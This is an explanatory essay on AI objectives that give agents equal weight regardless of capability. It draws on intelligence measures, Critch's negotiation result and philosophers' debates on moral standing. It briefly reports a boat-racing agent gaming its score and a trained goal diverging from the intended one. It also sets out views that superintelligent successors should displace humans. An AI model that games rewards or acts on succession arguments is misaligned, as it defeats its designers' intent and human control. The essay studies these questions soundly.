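# Agent objectives that do not reward intelligence or capability

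## What it means for an objective to reward capability

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Some alignment proposals would give an agent an objective under which other agents matter regardless of how capable they are. People would then matter to a system even if it were far smarter than they are.

These proposals are motivated by worry about superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. People treat one another tolerably well partly because the other side can trade, refuse or hit back. A superintelligence might have little to gain from people and little to fear from them, and some of those who worry about it doubt that trade would work at all across so wide a gap. Its concern for people would then have to come from its objective, because greater intelligence need not produce that concern. *Utility Functions*, a guide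 for theorists of artificial general intelligence, discusses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that making an AI more intelligent does not shrink the set of goals it could have.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *half baked alignment idea*, the user ozb asked for a utility function that values agents "regardless of their intelligence", so that a superintelligent system would treat people as it would want an even smarter being to treat it. ozb hoped to get this by training agents in an environment where strong agents need weak ones.

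### Agents, utility, reward and learned goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue goals, though people dispute which systems count as agents. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Suppose three agents share one solar plant. The strong system plans years ahead, the middling one manages its own week, and the weak one follows a few routines. (In the worry about superintelligence, the weak one stands for humanity.) All three need power, and in practice the strong system decides how much each gets. We can write an outcome as a list of their welfare levels, so (5, 4, 2) means 5 for the strong system, 4 for the middling one and 2 for the weak one. If the strong system's utility function is its own welfare, it prefers (6, 1, 1) to (5, 4, 2). If its utility function is the sum of all three welfare levels, it prefers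 (5, 4, 2), which totals 11, to (6, 1, 1), which totals 8.

In reinforcement learning, designers set a reward, a numerical signal that the agent learns by trial and error to maximise, instead of writing goals into the agent directly. This reward can fail to capture what the designers wanted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, retells how an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, scored well by circling endlessly and never finished the race.

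The goal an agent learns can also differ from the reward used to train it. Suppose the designers reward the strong system on every day that the weak one's battery meter reads full. The strong system might come to care about the weak one, about the meter, or about something else that correlated with full meters during training. Its behaviour would look the same in each case until it faced a situation where these goals required different actions. A proposal for an objective therefore needs both the utility function its designers want and a training process that they expect to produce it.

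### Measuring capability

Calling one system "strong" presupposes a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and AI research and condensed them into one sentence: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Capability is the same thing under another name. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

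$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action, and its rewards implicitly define the goal. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. $E$ is the set of all computable environments with this limit. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit. The weighted sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

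Suppose an environment with a three-bit description has weight 1/8, and one with a ten-bit description has weight 1/1024. A specialist that earns full reward in the ten-bit environment and none elsewhere scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns half the reward in the three-bit environment scores 0.0625 from that environment alone. Because simpler environments carry more weight, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

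Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical version that samples random programs as environments. They warn that scores for limited agents can depend heavily on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, that motivates the weights. The exact ranking of the strong and the middling system may therefore depend partly on convention. What follows uses only the general form of the measure, success averaged over many environments.

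That form has no term for anyone else's welfare. $\Upsilon$ measures agents, and nobody has to adopt it as a goal. It also ties capability to success only on average. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so the most intelligent agent scores the same as one that does nothing. They also describe a game in which a questioner points to ten-dollar notes one after another and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note each time until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. An intelligent player will have learned the pattern by then and will answer "Yes" and die, while a less intelligent one may answer "No" and survive.

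### Three ways of rewarding capability

An objective can value capability for its own sake. Suppose the strong system's utility function is total welfare plus total capability. The system will then divert power from the others' projects to upgrades, for itself or anyone else, whenever the gain in capability outweighs the loss in welfare.

An objective can also use capability to set how much an agent's interests count. Suppose the three systems have capabilities of 10, 3 and 1, and the utility function multiplies each one's welfare by its capability before adding. One unit of welfare for the strongest system then counts as much as ten for the weakest. Capability adds no value by itself under this function, because if everyone's welfare is zero, making a system more capable doesn't raise the total.

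Weights of this kind can appear even when nobody asks for them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players, perhaps two states or a couple buying a household robot, who jointly build a machine to act for them. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about how the world works, and each knows what the other believes. Critch proves that any Pareto optimal policy (one where no change helps one player without hurting the other) must judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If the players start with equal weights, and the first gave each of three successive observations a probability of 0.8 while the second gave each 0.5, their weights end up in the ratio 0.512 to 0.125, or about four to one.

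Both players can accept this in advance because each expects to be the one who is right. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later statement of the result, describes such a contract as implicitly settling bets between the parties. Good prediction is a large part of capability, so influence shifts towards the more capable player even though the two began as equals. Influence follows capability only loosely, since a lucky guess produces the same shift as a skilled forecast. There is no shift when the players share the same beliefs.

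ozb's follow-up post, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, lets weights back in by another door. It lists among the values to instil that intelligence is not the measure of worth. Worth goes instead with the capability to act as an agent, which means responding to incentives, communicating intentions and behaving predictably, and the post adds that these come in degrees. A system that communicates better would then presumably be worth more.

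The remaining way to reward capability lies outside the utility function, in an environment where only capable systems succeed. Suppose the solar plant hands out power through a daily bidding contest, and all three systems are trained with one point of reward per unit of power won. The strong system collects nearly all the points, even though the rule is the same for everyone. ozb noted this problem, writing that intelligence could not be the only predictor of success in the proposed training world.

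Blocking one of these does not block the others. A utility function that simply adds up welfare puts no value on capability and no extra weight on the capable, yet agents who get their resources through the bidding contest will still end up rich or poor depending on how intelligent they are. Replacing the contest with equal rations stops the environment from favouring the strong. But if the strong system still multiplies welfare by capability, it will sacrifice the weak system first when a shortage forces a choice.

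### A test for capability neutrality

A capability-neutral objective gives each agent's interests the same weight whatever the agent's capability. One can test for this by swapping the capabilities of any two agents while holding everyone's welfare fixed. The objective's value must not change.

The table applies the test to five objectives, starting from welfares of (5, 4, 2) and capabilities of (10, 3, 1). The last two columns show two other checks.

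| Objective | Start | Strong and weak swap capabilities | Weak gains 1 capability, welfare unchanged | Strong and weak swap welfares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfares | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Sum of welfares, each multiplied by capability | 64 | 37 | 66 | 37 |
| Sum of welfares plus total capability | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The strong system's welfare only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

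The swap detects capability weights, but it misses an objective that values capability for its own sake, because swapping capabilities between agents doesn't change their total. A stricter check detects that objective by changing one agent's capability while holding everyone's welfare fixed. An objective that passes this check for every possible change responds to capability only through its effect on welfare. Welfare economists have a narrower category. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) call a rule for ranking outcomes welfarist if it ignores all information except welfare.

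A more awkward case is pure selfishness, which passes the capability swap. A strong system that cares only about itself gives other agents a weight of zero, and would still do so if they were brilliant. But it fails the impartiality requirement that economists usually impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes this requirement as symmetry, meaning that the social total stays the same when two individuals exchange positions in the distribution. To be called "neutral", an objective has to pass this check as well, at least among the agents it counts.

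No check on the objective can detect the bidding contest. That takes a look at the environment.

### What the test leaves open

The first gap concerns who counts. Blackorby and colleagues assume for simplicity that only human well-being matters, but note that others would include every creature capable of pleasure and pain. An objective could be impartial between a strong system and a middling one while leaving out a weak one. If a system must reach some level of capability to be counted, then capability determines whether it counts but not how much.

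The test also needs a measure of welfare, and it can use any measure. Blackorby and colleagues count understanding and accomplishment as part of well-being, along with enjoyment, health and autonomy. A more capable agent will tend to understand and accomplish more, so by this measure its capability may raise its welfare. The swap can't reveal this because it holds welfare fixed. Adding up welfare also requires that one unit mean the same for each agent. If the strong system's welfare is recorded in units a tenth the size, its 5 becomes 50 and far outweighs the other two agents' welfare in the sum. Being able to compare gains and losses across agents is enough for a sum. Finding the worst-off agent requires comparing levels of welfare instead, and needs no measure of gains and losses.

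Another choice is how to combine gains and losses. The sum of welfares is higher for the lopsided outcome (9, 2, 1) than for the more even outcome (4, 4, 3), by 12 to 11, but the welfare of the worst-off is higher in the even one, by 3 to 1. Between these two rules are those with some inequality aversion, which count a gain for more when it goes to someone who has less. One such rule adds the square roots of the welfares, which gives about 5.4 for the lopsided outcome and 5.7 for the even one. All three rules pass every check in the table, but the strong system would run the solar plant quite differently under each, especially if it gets more welfare than the others from each unit of power.

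### Valuing an agent and needing it

Good treatment of the weak does not show that an agent values them. Suppose a weak system tends the pumps that cool a strong system's processors. A strong system that cares only for itself will send the weak one power every day, because it needs its processors kept cool. A strong system that maximises total welfare may send the same amount each day.

An agent values another as an end if a rise in the other's welfare raises the agent's utility even when everything else it cares about is held constant. It values the other as a means if that rise matters to the agent only through its effects on something else. Once the strong system has built its own pump, the selfish version has no reason to keep the weak one supplied, while the version that values the weak one as an end still does.

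A test of cooperation can easily measure how skilled an agent is at cooperating rather than whether it values cooperation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to "cooperative intelligence", the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of partners as well as environments. In its scenarios, an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains that it shares with others. This suits the paper's purpose of measuring a skill, but a selfish agent that is good at finding such gains could score very well.

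An agent that values the weak system as an end might still cut the system's power if that power would do more good elsewhere, but it would count the system's loss against the decision.

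## Whether intelligence should affect how much an agent counts

A designer who writes a capability-neutral objective takes a side in an older dispute about standing, which is whether, and how much, a being's interests count for their own sake. Most of the philosophers in that dispute compared people with less intelligent animals, but people would be less intelligent than a superintelligence. An argument that people outrank mice because people think better might also imply that a superintelligence outranks people.

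The rival views differ in how much weight they give each system's losses. The table shows how much equally bad losses count under four rules, for the three systems at the solar plant and a fourth that is weaker than all three. The exact numbers are only illustrative.

| Rule | Capability 0.5 | Capability 1 | Capability 3 | Capability 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One line at 1, half weight below it | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
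| Lines at 1 and 5, double weight above 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight equal to capability | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The one-line rule gives the original three systems the same weights as the equal rule. It protects the weak system only as long as the line stays low and nobody adds a second line above it.

### Equal consideration of interests

Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, argued for equal weight. His case rests on three premises:

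1. A difference in ability does not by itself justify giving one being's interests more consideration than another's.
2. A being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and needs no further capacity to have them.
3. We can compare the interests of different beings well enough to tell roughly when they are alike.

Singer concludes that similar interests deserve the same weight, whoever has them. To show that ability should not change this weight, he points out that people differ in intelligence, moral capacity and much else, so anyone who based equality on people actually being equal would have to give it up. He sees equality instead as a rule for how to treat people. The version of *All Animals Are Equal* in his book *Animal Liberation* quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote of enslaved people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Jefferson added that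 Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people.

A believer in hierarchy can accept that unequal ability does not logically imply unequal consideration, and then add a moral principle that connects the two. Singer replies by asking how higher intelligence can entitle humans to exploit animals if, as he expects readers to agree, it does not entitle one human to use another. This argument works well against people who already believe in human equality, but it does not work against someone willing to rank humans by intelligence too.

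Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, raises a different objection to "equality of consideration". Read as a procedure, it requires only that unequal treatment be justified, and slave and caste systems could meet that requirement. Singer's principle is stricter because it fixes in advance how much weight each interest gets, so a slaveholder who discounts a slave's pain violates it. But it contains no separate ban on slavery, which is wrong under the principle because of its effects on the interests of everyone involved.

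Singer follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in using the capacity to suffer to decide which beings have interests. Kicking a stone along a road does not harm it, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. He says that drawing the boundary at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour. Whether sentience is the right boundary is a separate dispute. Even someone who accepts it could ask why a mouse's interests should weigh as much as a person's, so the case for equal weight depends mainly on the claim about ability.

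Interests are also hard to compare. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal*, wonders how anyone would compare a dog's complex interest in sniffing with a child's interest in jigsaw puzzles. Singer answers that rough comparisons are enough, because many practices harm animals far more than they benefit people. That answer is weaker for artificial systems, because we have some idea of what hurts a pig but much less of what, if anything, would hurt a solar plant's controller.

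### The range property

Rawls thought that equality did need a basis in some feature of the beings concerned. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with the capacity for moral personality, at or above some minimum, is entitled to equal justice. Moral personality means being able to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice.
2. Meeting the minimum is a range property: those who meet it do so equally, even though their capacities differ.
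3. Differences above the minimum are natural assets like any other talent, and do not change anyone's basic rights.

Rawls explained the idea of a range property using the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the centre. By the same reasoning, a judge with an exceptional sense of fairness may deserve the benefits attached to judicial office, but has no more basic liberty than anyone else.

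The minimum is hard to define. Rawls admits that moral personality is a vague notion and says that his account is not, strictly, an argument. He counts the capacity even when it is undeveloped, so infants qualify. Singer objects to such appeals to potential on the grounds that a fetus has the same potential, and so do an egg and a sperm taken together. Arneson allows that the boundary could be a wide grey area instead of a sharp line, so that a tiny difference in capacity would not make an enormous difference in status. He still thinks where the grey area falls looks arbitrary.

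The circle shows that a range property is coherent, but not that one should matter morally. Arneson compares the view to a rule that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen because tall is better than short. If height matters, why shouldn't someone seven feet tall rank higher still? Jeremy Waldron defends range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017) by comparing them to legal jurisdiction. A town on a state's border is as fully subject to the state's law as a town in the middle. Distance from the border is irrelevant because the purpose of jurisdiction is to settle which authority governs a place. A defender of equal standing needs a similar purpose to explain why differences within the range don't matter.

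Rawls gives two reasons for ignoring differences above the minimum. One is that his theory doesn't maximise anything, whereas his critics tend to assume a theory that maximises something, such as total satisfaction. In a maximising theory of that kind, any difference in people's capacity for satisfaction could change the total and so justify unequal rights. Rawls has no need to look for these differences, but this leaves open why capacity matters at the minimum itself.

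The other reason is reciprocity: "Those who can give justice are owed justice." The test here is a sense of justice, not intelligence as such, so a brilliant system without one would fail and ordinary people would pass. Rawls leaves open whether passing is necessary for equal justice or only sufficient. Arneson replies that the disposition to be fair and the ability to work out what fairness requires both come in degrees, which again raises the question of whether agents with more of them should count for more.

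Ian Carter has tried to supply the missing purpose. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, makes the link to Rawls explicit. Once someone's basic capacities as an agent are above a minimum, respect requires us not to act on assessments of how far they exceed it. Carter accepts that people differ in these capacities, but says that status ought to depend on being within the range above the minimum.

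This seems to rule out much of ordinary life, since people judge each other's abilities constantly. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds by separating basic agential capacities from others. On his "twofold" account, individuals should not act on assessments of one another's basic capacities, and the state should also ignore certain non-basic ones. A friend could then notice that you are bad at chess without judging your competence to run your own life. A system that controls everyone's electricity looks more like a state than a friend, so the stricter requirement would presumably apply to it.

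Critics have also objected that opacity is not always the right attitude. In the talk abstract *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (PhilEvents), Carter responds by distinguishing several contexts of what he calls "evaluative abstinence". A doctor deciding whether a patient can consent, for instance, has to assess the patient's reasoning. A superintelligence looking after people would constantly face such decisions, and its standard for competent reasoning might be far higher than ours. Carter's view would restrain it only if the minimum standard stayed where humans now set it.

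### Why a capacity that varies should give equal standing

Arneson calls the underlying difficulty the "Singer Problem", because Singer had used it against defenders of special status for humans. It arises when someone holds all of these together:

- People have higher standing than other animals because of their superior cognitive capacities.
- Those capacities vary from person to person.
- All people have equal standing.

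The capacities that give people a higher moral standing than chimpanzees would also seem to give some people a higher standing than others, because people have them to different degrees. Singer avoids this conclusion by rejecting the idea that people have a higher standing. Rawls and Carter keep that idea, and try to explain why differences in capacity matter for reaching the threshold for that standing but not above it.

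Another way to avoid the problem is to find a capacity that one either has or lacks entirely. Arneson considers Immanuel Kant's view that people have dignity because they can set ends for themselves and govern their choices by what they think is right. Perhaps someone who sets simple ends has this freedom as fully as someone who sets elaborate ones. Arneson then imagines a creature that sets an end only once a decade, such as eating lunch now, and does so three times in its life. Few of us would call it a person because it can do this. We care about the ability to set sensible ends at a reasonable pace and in response to complicated considerations, and that ability comes in degrees.

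He sees the same problem with Harry Frankfurt's proposal that persons are beings with desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A deer in heat might feel a passing revulsion at its usual desire to graze, which would give it the required kind of desire without making it a person.

According to Galeotti (2018), the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes moral equality instead of looking for a shared property, then examines what is wrong with violating it. This approach may explain well why humiliating or enslaving someone is wrong, but a designer who adopted it would still have to decide which systems can be wronged in these ways.

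Arneson is unconvinced by every solution he examines. He regards this as indirect support for utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total satisfaction of interests. If like interests always count the same, utilitarians don't need to show that any group of beings is equal. He calls this a nontrivial advantage but not a decisive one, since utilitarianism faces many other objections.

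### Graded standing

Shelly Kagan accepts the conclusion that Rawls tries to avoid. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he argues that animals count but count less than people do. His reasoning comes to this:

1. People have higher standing than mice because of their more developed psychological capacities.
2. Those capacities come in degrees across the animal world.
3. If the basis of standing comes in degrees, standing should too.

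On Kagan's view, a pain of a given size matters more in a dog than in a mouse, and more still in a person. This is close to the bottom row of the table, but Kagan considers a range of psychological capacities, while Legg and Hutter's measure covers only success at achieving goals.

Singer would reject the starting point. He can say that we usually favour people over mice because people often have more at stake, which requires no difference in standing. Kagan answers with an argument from inequality aversion. Mice have far less welfare than people, so if their welfare had the same standing, we might owe them enormous transfers. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that mice must have lower standing. A defender of equal weight could accept the transfers in principle or give up inequality aversion.

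It is hard to dispute that capacities come in degrees, so most objections are to the step from graded capacities to graded moral standing, which appears to rank people against one another. Kagan replies that a workable morality has to use a few broad levels, because we know little about individual minds and fine distinctions would be hard to apply. Ordinary people would all be at the same level.

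Arneson considers a similar argument, which he calls deflating the issue. Attempts to sort people by their rational capacities are unreliable and prejudiced, so equality may be a good working rule even if it is not fundamental. He doubts that most people think this way, because they want equal rights even where nobody disputes that one person is less intelligent than another. The argument also depends on the limits of whoever applies the rule, and a superintelligence might measure minds accurately and apply a thousand levels without difficulty.

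### Standing above that of people

On the fully graded view, a system with a hundred times a person's weight could justify imposing a serious loss on that person to spare itself a minor one. People's treatment of animals gives some idea of where this can lead. Moret points out in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that humans have caused animals immense suffering for the small benefit of enjoying their taste. This is evidence about human behaviour, though, and a system with graded weights might behave better, since it would at least count the animals' pain.

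Someone can always propose a second threshold, even if a single one looks safer. Arneson imagines a claim that the gap between the most perceptive saints and the least reflective villains matters as much as the gap between persons and near-persons. He asks, "What mistake does this claim embody?" and doesn't find one. The gap between a superintelligence and those villains would be much wider.

Philosophers discussed this possibility in debates about human enhancement. Jeff McMahan took it seriously in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). If higher capacities explain why it is worse to kill a person than an animal, beings with still higher capacities might have stronger protection than people do.

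Allen Buchanan was more sceptical in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He understood personhood as a threshold, so having more of the same capacities does not make someone more of a person. To justify a higher status, an enhanced being would presumably need a different kind of capacity, and it is hard to say what that would be. This demand is reasonable, but our failure to imagine a further threshold may reflect our own limitations, just as a mouse could hardly describe the capacities that separate it from us.

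Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), argued that Buchanan's response fails and offered another. Even if the arrival of higher beings made it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, he argued, the higher beings would themselves have strong protection against harm, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. This has some force as a reply to the objection to enhancement that Douglas was answering, but it offers little comfort to the people who would lose protection.

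Intelligence can also affect how much an agent counts through the definition of misfortune. Arneson discusses an earlier proposal by McMahan that someone's misfortune depends on the gap between their actual welfare and the welfare their native capacities made possible. McMahan wanted to explain why a rhinoceros is not unfortunate for being unable to enjoy opera. Arneson applies the proposal to three people. One is poor and has little talent, another is poor and gifted, and the third is rich and was extraordinarily gifted until an accident reduced her to ordinary ability, though she still has good prospects. The third has fallen furthest below her potential, so a society that compensates misfortune in this sense would tax the other two to help her. By the same measure, a superintelligence that had to run at human level for a day might count as more unfortunate than any human alive.

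A designer can give every agent equal weight in a utility function without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more if the designer instead tells a system to work out what morality requires and act on it. If the system concluded that more intelligent agents count for more, it would be following its instructions by acting on that conclusion.

### The view that intelligence has value in itself

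Some people would welcome a future in which more intelligent beings take over. The idea that lesser minds exist for the sake of greater ones is old. Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, traces it to Aristotle, who ranked nature by reasoning ability and held that plants exist for animals and animals for man. Its recent defenders usually claim only that intelligence, or what it makes possible, is so valuable that its growth should take priority over keeping humans in charge.

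Daniel Faggella, who writes on the governance of advanced AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it determine the future. Faggella looks for consciousness and the capacity to keep developing new powers in addition to problem-solving ability, so a blind optimiser that merely defeated humanity would not qualify.

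Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He reasons that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to acquire resources and power over time. Sutton encourages people to think of such systems as humanity's offspring and to take pride in them.

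Most people think that a human life contains goods a mouse can't have, such as understanding, friendship and art. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible goods were exactly the ones humans can have. A mind that understood far more might have a far better life, and its existence might make the universe better.

Sutton's reasons for inevitability, however, describe who tends to gain power, which doesn't establish that the result would be good. Arneson mentions science fiction in which incredibly intelligent beings have entirely predatory desires, and suggests that we may value humanity partly for its sympathy and friendliness. Legg and Hutter's measure would rank such predators very highly. Faggella's further conditions help exclude them, but they do this by making intelligence only part of what matters.

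The value of a new mind also doesn't cancel the claims of those who already exist. Parents can think it wonderful to have a brilliant child without concluding that the child may take their neighbours' food. An argument that people should give way to a valuable new mind must show that its value outweighs what they would lose. If an objective adds total capability to total welfare, a large enough increase in capability will automatically outweigh those losses.

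### Equal weight when the stakes are unequal

Giving equal weight to equal interests can still lead to different treatment. Singer notes that since a pig can't vote, it makes no sense to talk about its right to vote. Concern for children in America requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only company, adequate food and room to run.

Suppose the solar plant has only enough power left to keep one system running overnight. Without power, the strong system will lose a calculation it has worked on for years, which will lower its welfare by 6 units. The weak system will have an unpleasant night, which will lower its welfare by 2. Half the power would not keep either one running. Under equal weight, the strong system gets all the power. Every other rule in the table gives the same result, so an observer couldn't tell from this choice which rule the plant was using.

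If the stakes are reversed, so that the strong system would lose 2 and the weak one 6, equal weight favours the weak system. A rule that counts the strong system double still favours the weak one, by 6 to 4. The rule that weights by capability gives the power to the strong system, by 20 to 6. Detecting extra weight for intelligence requires cases like this, in which the less intelligent being has more to lose. The smaller the extra weight, the closer the stakes must be.

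But a more intelligent being may have more at stake in nearly every conflict. Arneson raises this against Singer: if a human's interests are richer than a baboon's, a genius's interests may be richer than an average person's. How far this goes depends on the theory of welfare. If only pleasure counts, a genius has no automatic advantage. If the highest intellectual achievements count for far more than other satisfactions, most people's interests will have very little weight in practice. (The extreme case is a utility monster, a being that gains so much from every resource that it should get all of them.)

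The problem is clearest in the case of death. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer gives an animal's suffering the same weight as equal human suffering, but allows that a person's death can matter more because people can plan ahead. In Cato Unbound's *Why Care About Equality* (2006), he acknowledges that his view conflicts with common convictions about killing humans who lack normal cognitive capacities. The strong system at the solar plant might have plans that stretch over centuries. If permanent shutdown would deprive it of 60 units of welfare and the weak system of 20, counting each unit equally favors saving the strong system.

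Under inequality aversion, the power would instead go to the weak system if its losses counted more than three times as much because it had less welfare to begin with. Rawls's approach gives equal basic rights priority over gains in total welfare. Such rights would stop the strong system from dismantling the weak one for parts, however much the strong one stood to gain, but they would not settle which of the two should get the power for the last night.

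## Deciding who counts as an agent, and how to count copies

An objective that gives every agent equal weight needs a rule for what counts as an agent. A rule that is too broad would require a capable system running a solar plant to share electricity with thermostats, while one that is too narrow could exclude infants. The objective also needs a rule for counting copies, because software could otherwise gain weight by copying itself.

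### Five tests on six cases

ozb proposed counting anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm the AI. A rock can do harm by falling on something, but no reward or threat will change where it falls. A company passes easily. An infant responds to some incentives and communicates by crying, yet it can do very little for or against a superintelligence. A commenter on *half baked alignment idea* asked whether animals count too, and what the AI should do about someone who steps on an ant by accident.

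In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the "intentional stance" towards it really has beliefs and desires. Taking this stance means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The method must also tell us something new. If we suppose that a lectern wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, we can predict that it will stay where it is, but we already knew that, so the lectern doesn't qualify. The method works for people, most mammals, insects and even clams. It barely works for a thermostat, which might have half a dozen beliefs about a boiler.

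*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and uses experiments to find such systems. Its example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this will choose left.

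Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent only if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

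The remaining candidates are sentience (the capacity to have feelings) and having interests (things can go better or worse for the being itself). Singer ties interests to sentience, but others don't. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that if preferences are just whatever helps explain goal-directed behaviour, we can attribute them to a digital mind without deciding whether it is conscious.

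The table applies all five tests. Many entries are judgements that the tests' proposers might dispute.

| Case | Incentives, communication, help or harm | Intentional stance | Causal definition | Sentience | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Barely | Only with its designers | Almost certainly not | Only if trivial preferences are enough |
| Ant | Partly | Yes | As far as it learns | Unclear | Probably, if preferences are enough |
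| Infant | Partly | Yes | As far as it learns | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, apart from its people | Only if preferences are enough |

It is hard to say whether a language model is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) links current disputes over this question to an old disagreement about thermostats. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, because it can no longer adapt to a change in the effects of its actions. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training too, but the model can often adapt if someone describes the change in its prompt, so it would presumably meet this criterion to that extent.

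A company does better than an infant on ozb's test, though the infant has the stronger claim to sentience. Skill at acting is therefore the wrong thing to test for if the aim is to protect whoever can be hurt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) warns that AI researchers use much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings, so a program can meet their conditions without having anything at stake. Sentience is much harder to test for, though. Moving a goal and watching whether a system still pursues it doesn't reveal sentience, and a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

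### Tests that depend on the observer

The commenter who asked about ants also asked what would happen if the AI defined an intelligent agent relative to itself and then became "smart enough to rationally think of us like ants".

Robert Nozick had raised a similar objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to us. If being a believer only means that an observer finds the intentional stance useful, then we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

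Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a definition that lets us put numbers on this. An observer can describe a system as a device, with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, with a goal that it pursues. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. In one version, a description's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose there is only one description of each kind and both predict a person's morning perfectly. If a human observer needs 20 bits to describe the goal and 30 to describe the mechanism, the probability that the person is an agent is

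$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-20}+2^{-30}} \approx 0.999$$

A superintelligence that already knew the person's brain in detail might need only 15 bits for the mechanism, and the probability would then be about 0.03, even though the person hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues don't discuss moral standing, but they suggest that the starting weights could depend on the observer's background knowledge and computational limits.

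Dennett replies to Nozick that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, Martians who could predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This seems to answer whether people have beliefs, but it helps a designer less, because the stance works on ants too. A superintelligence could agree that both ants and people have beliefs and desires, and still set its threshold for counting as an agent far above both.

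Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables to use in tracing the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. We could even say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same.

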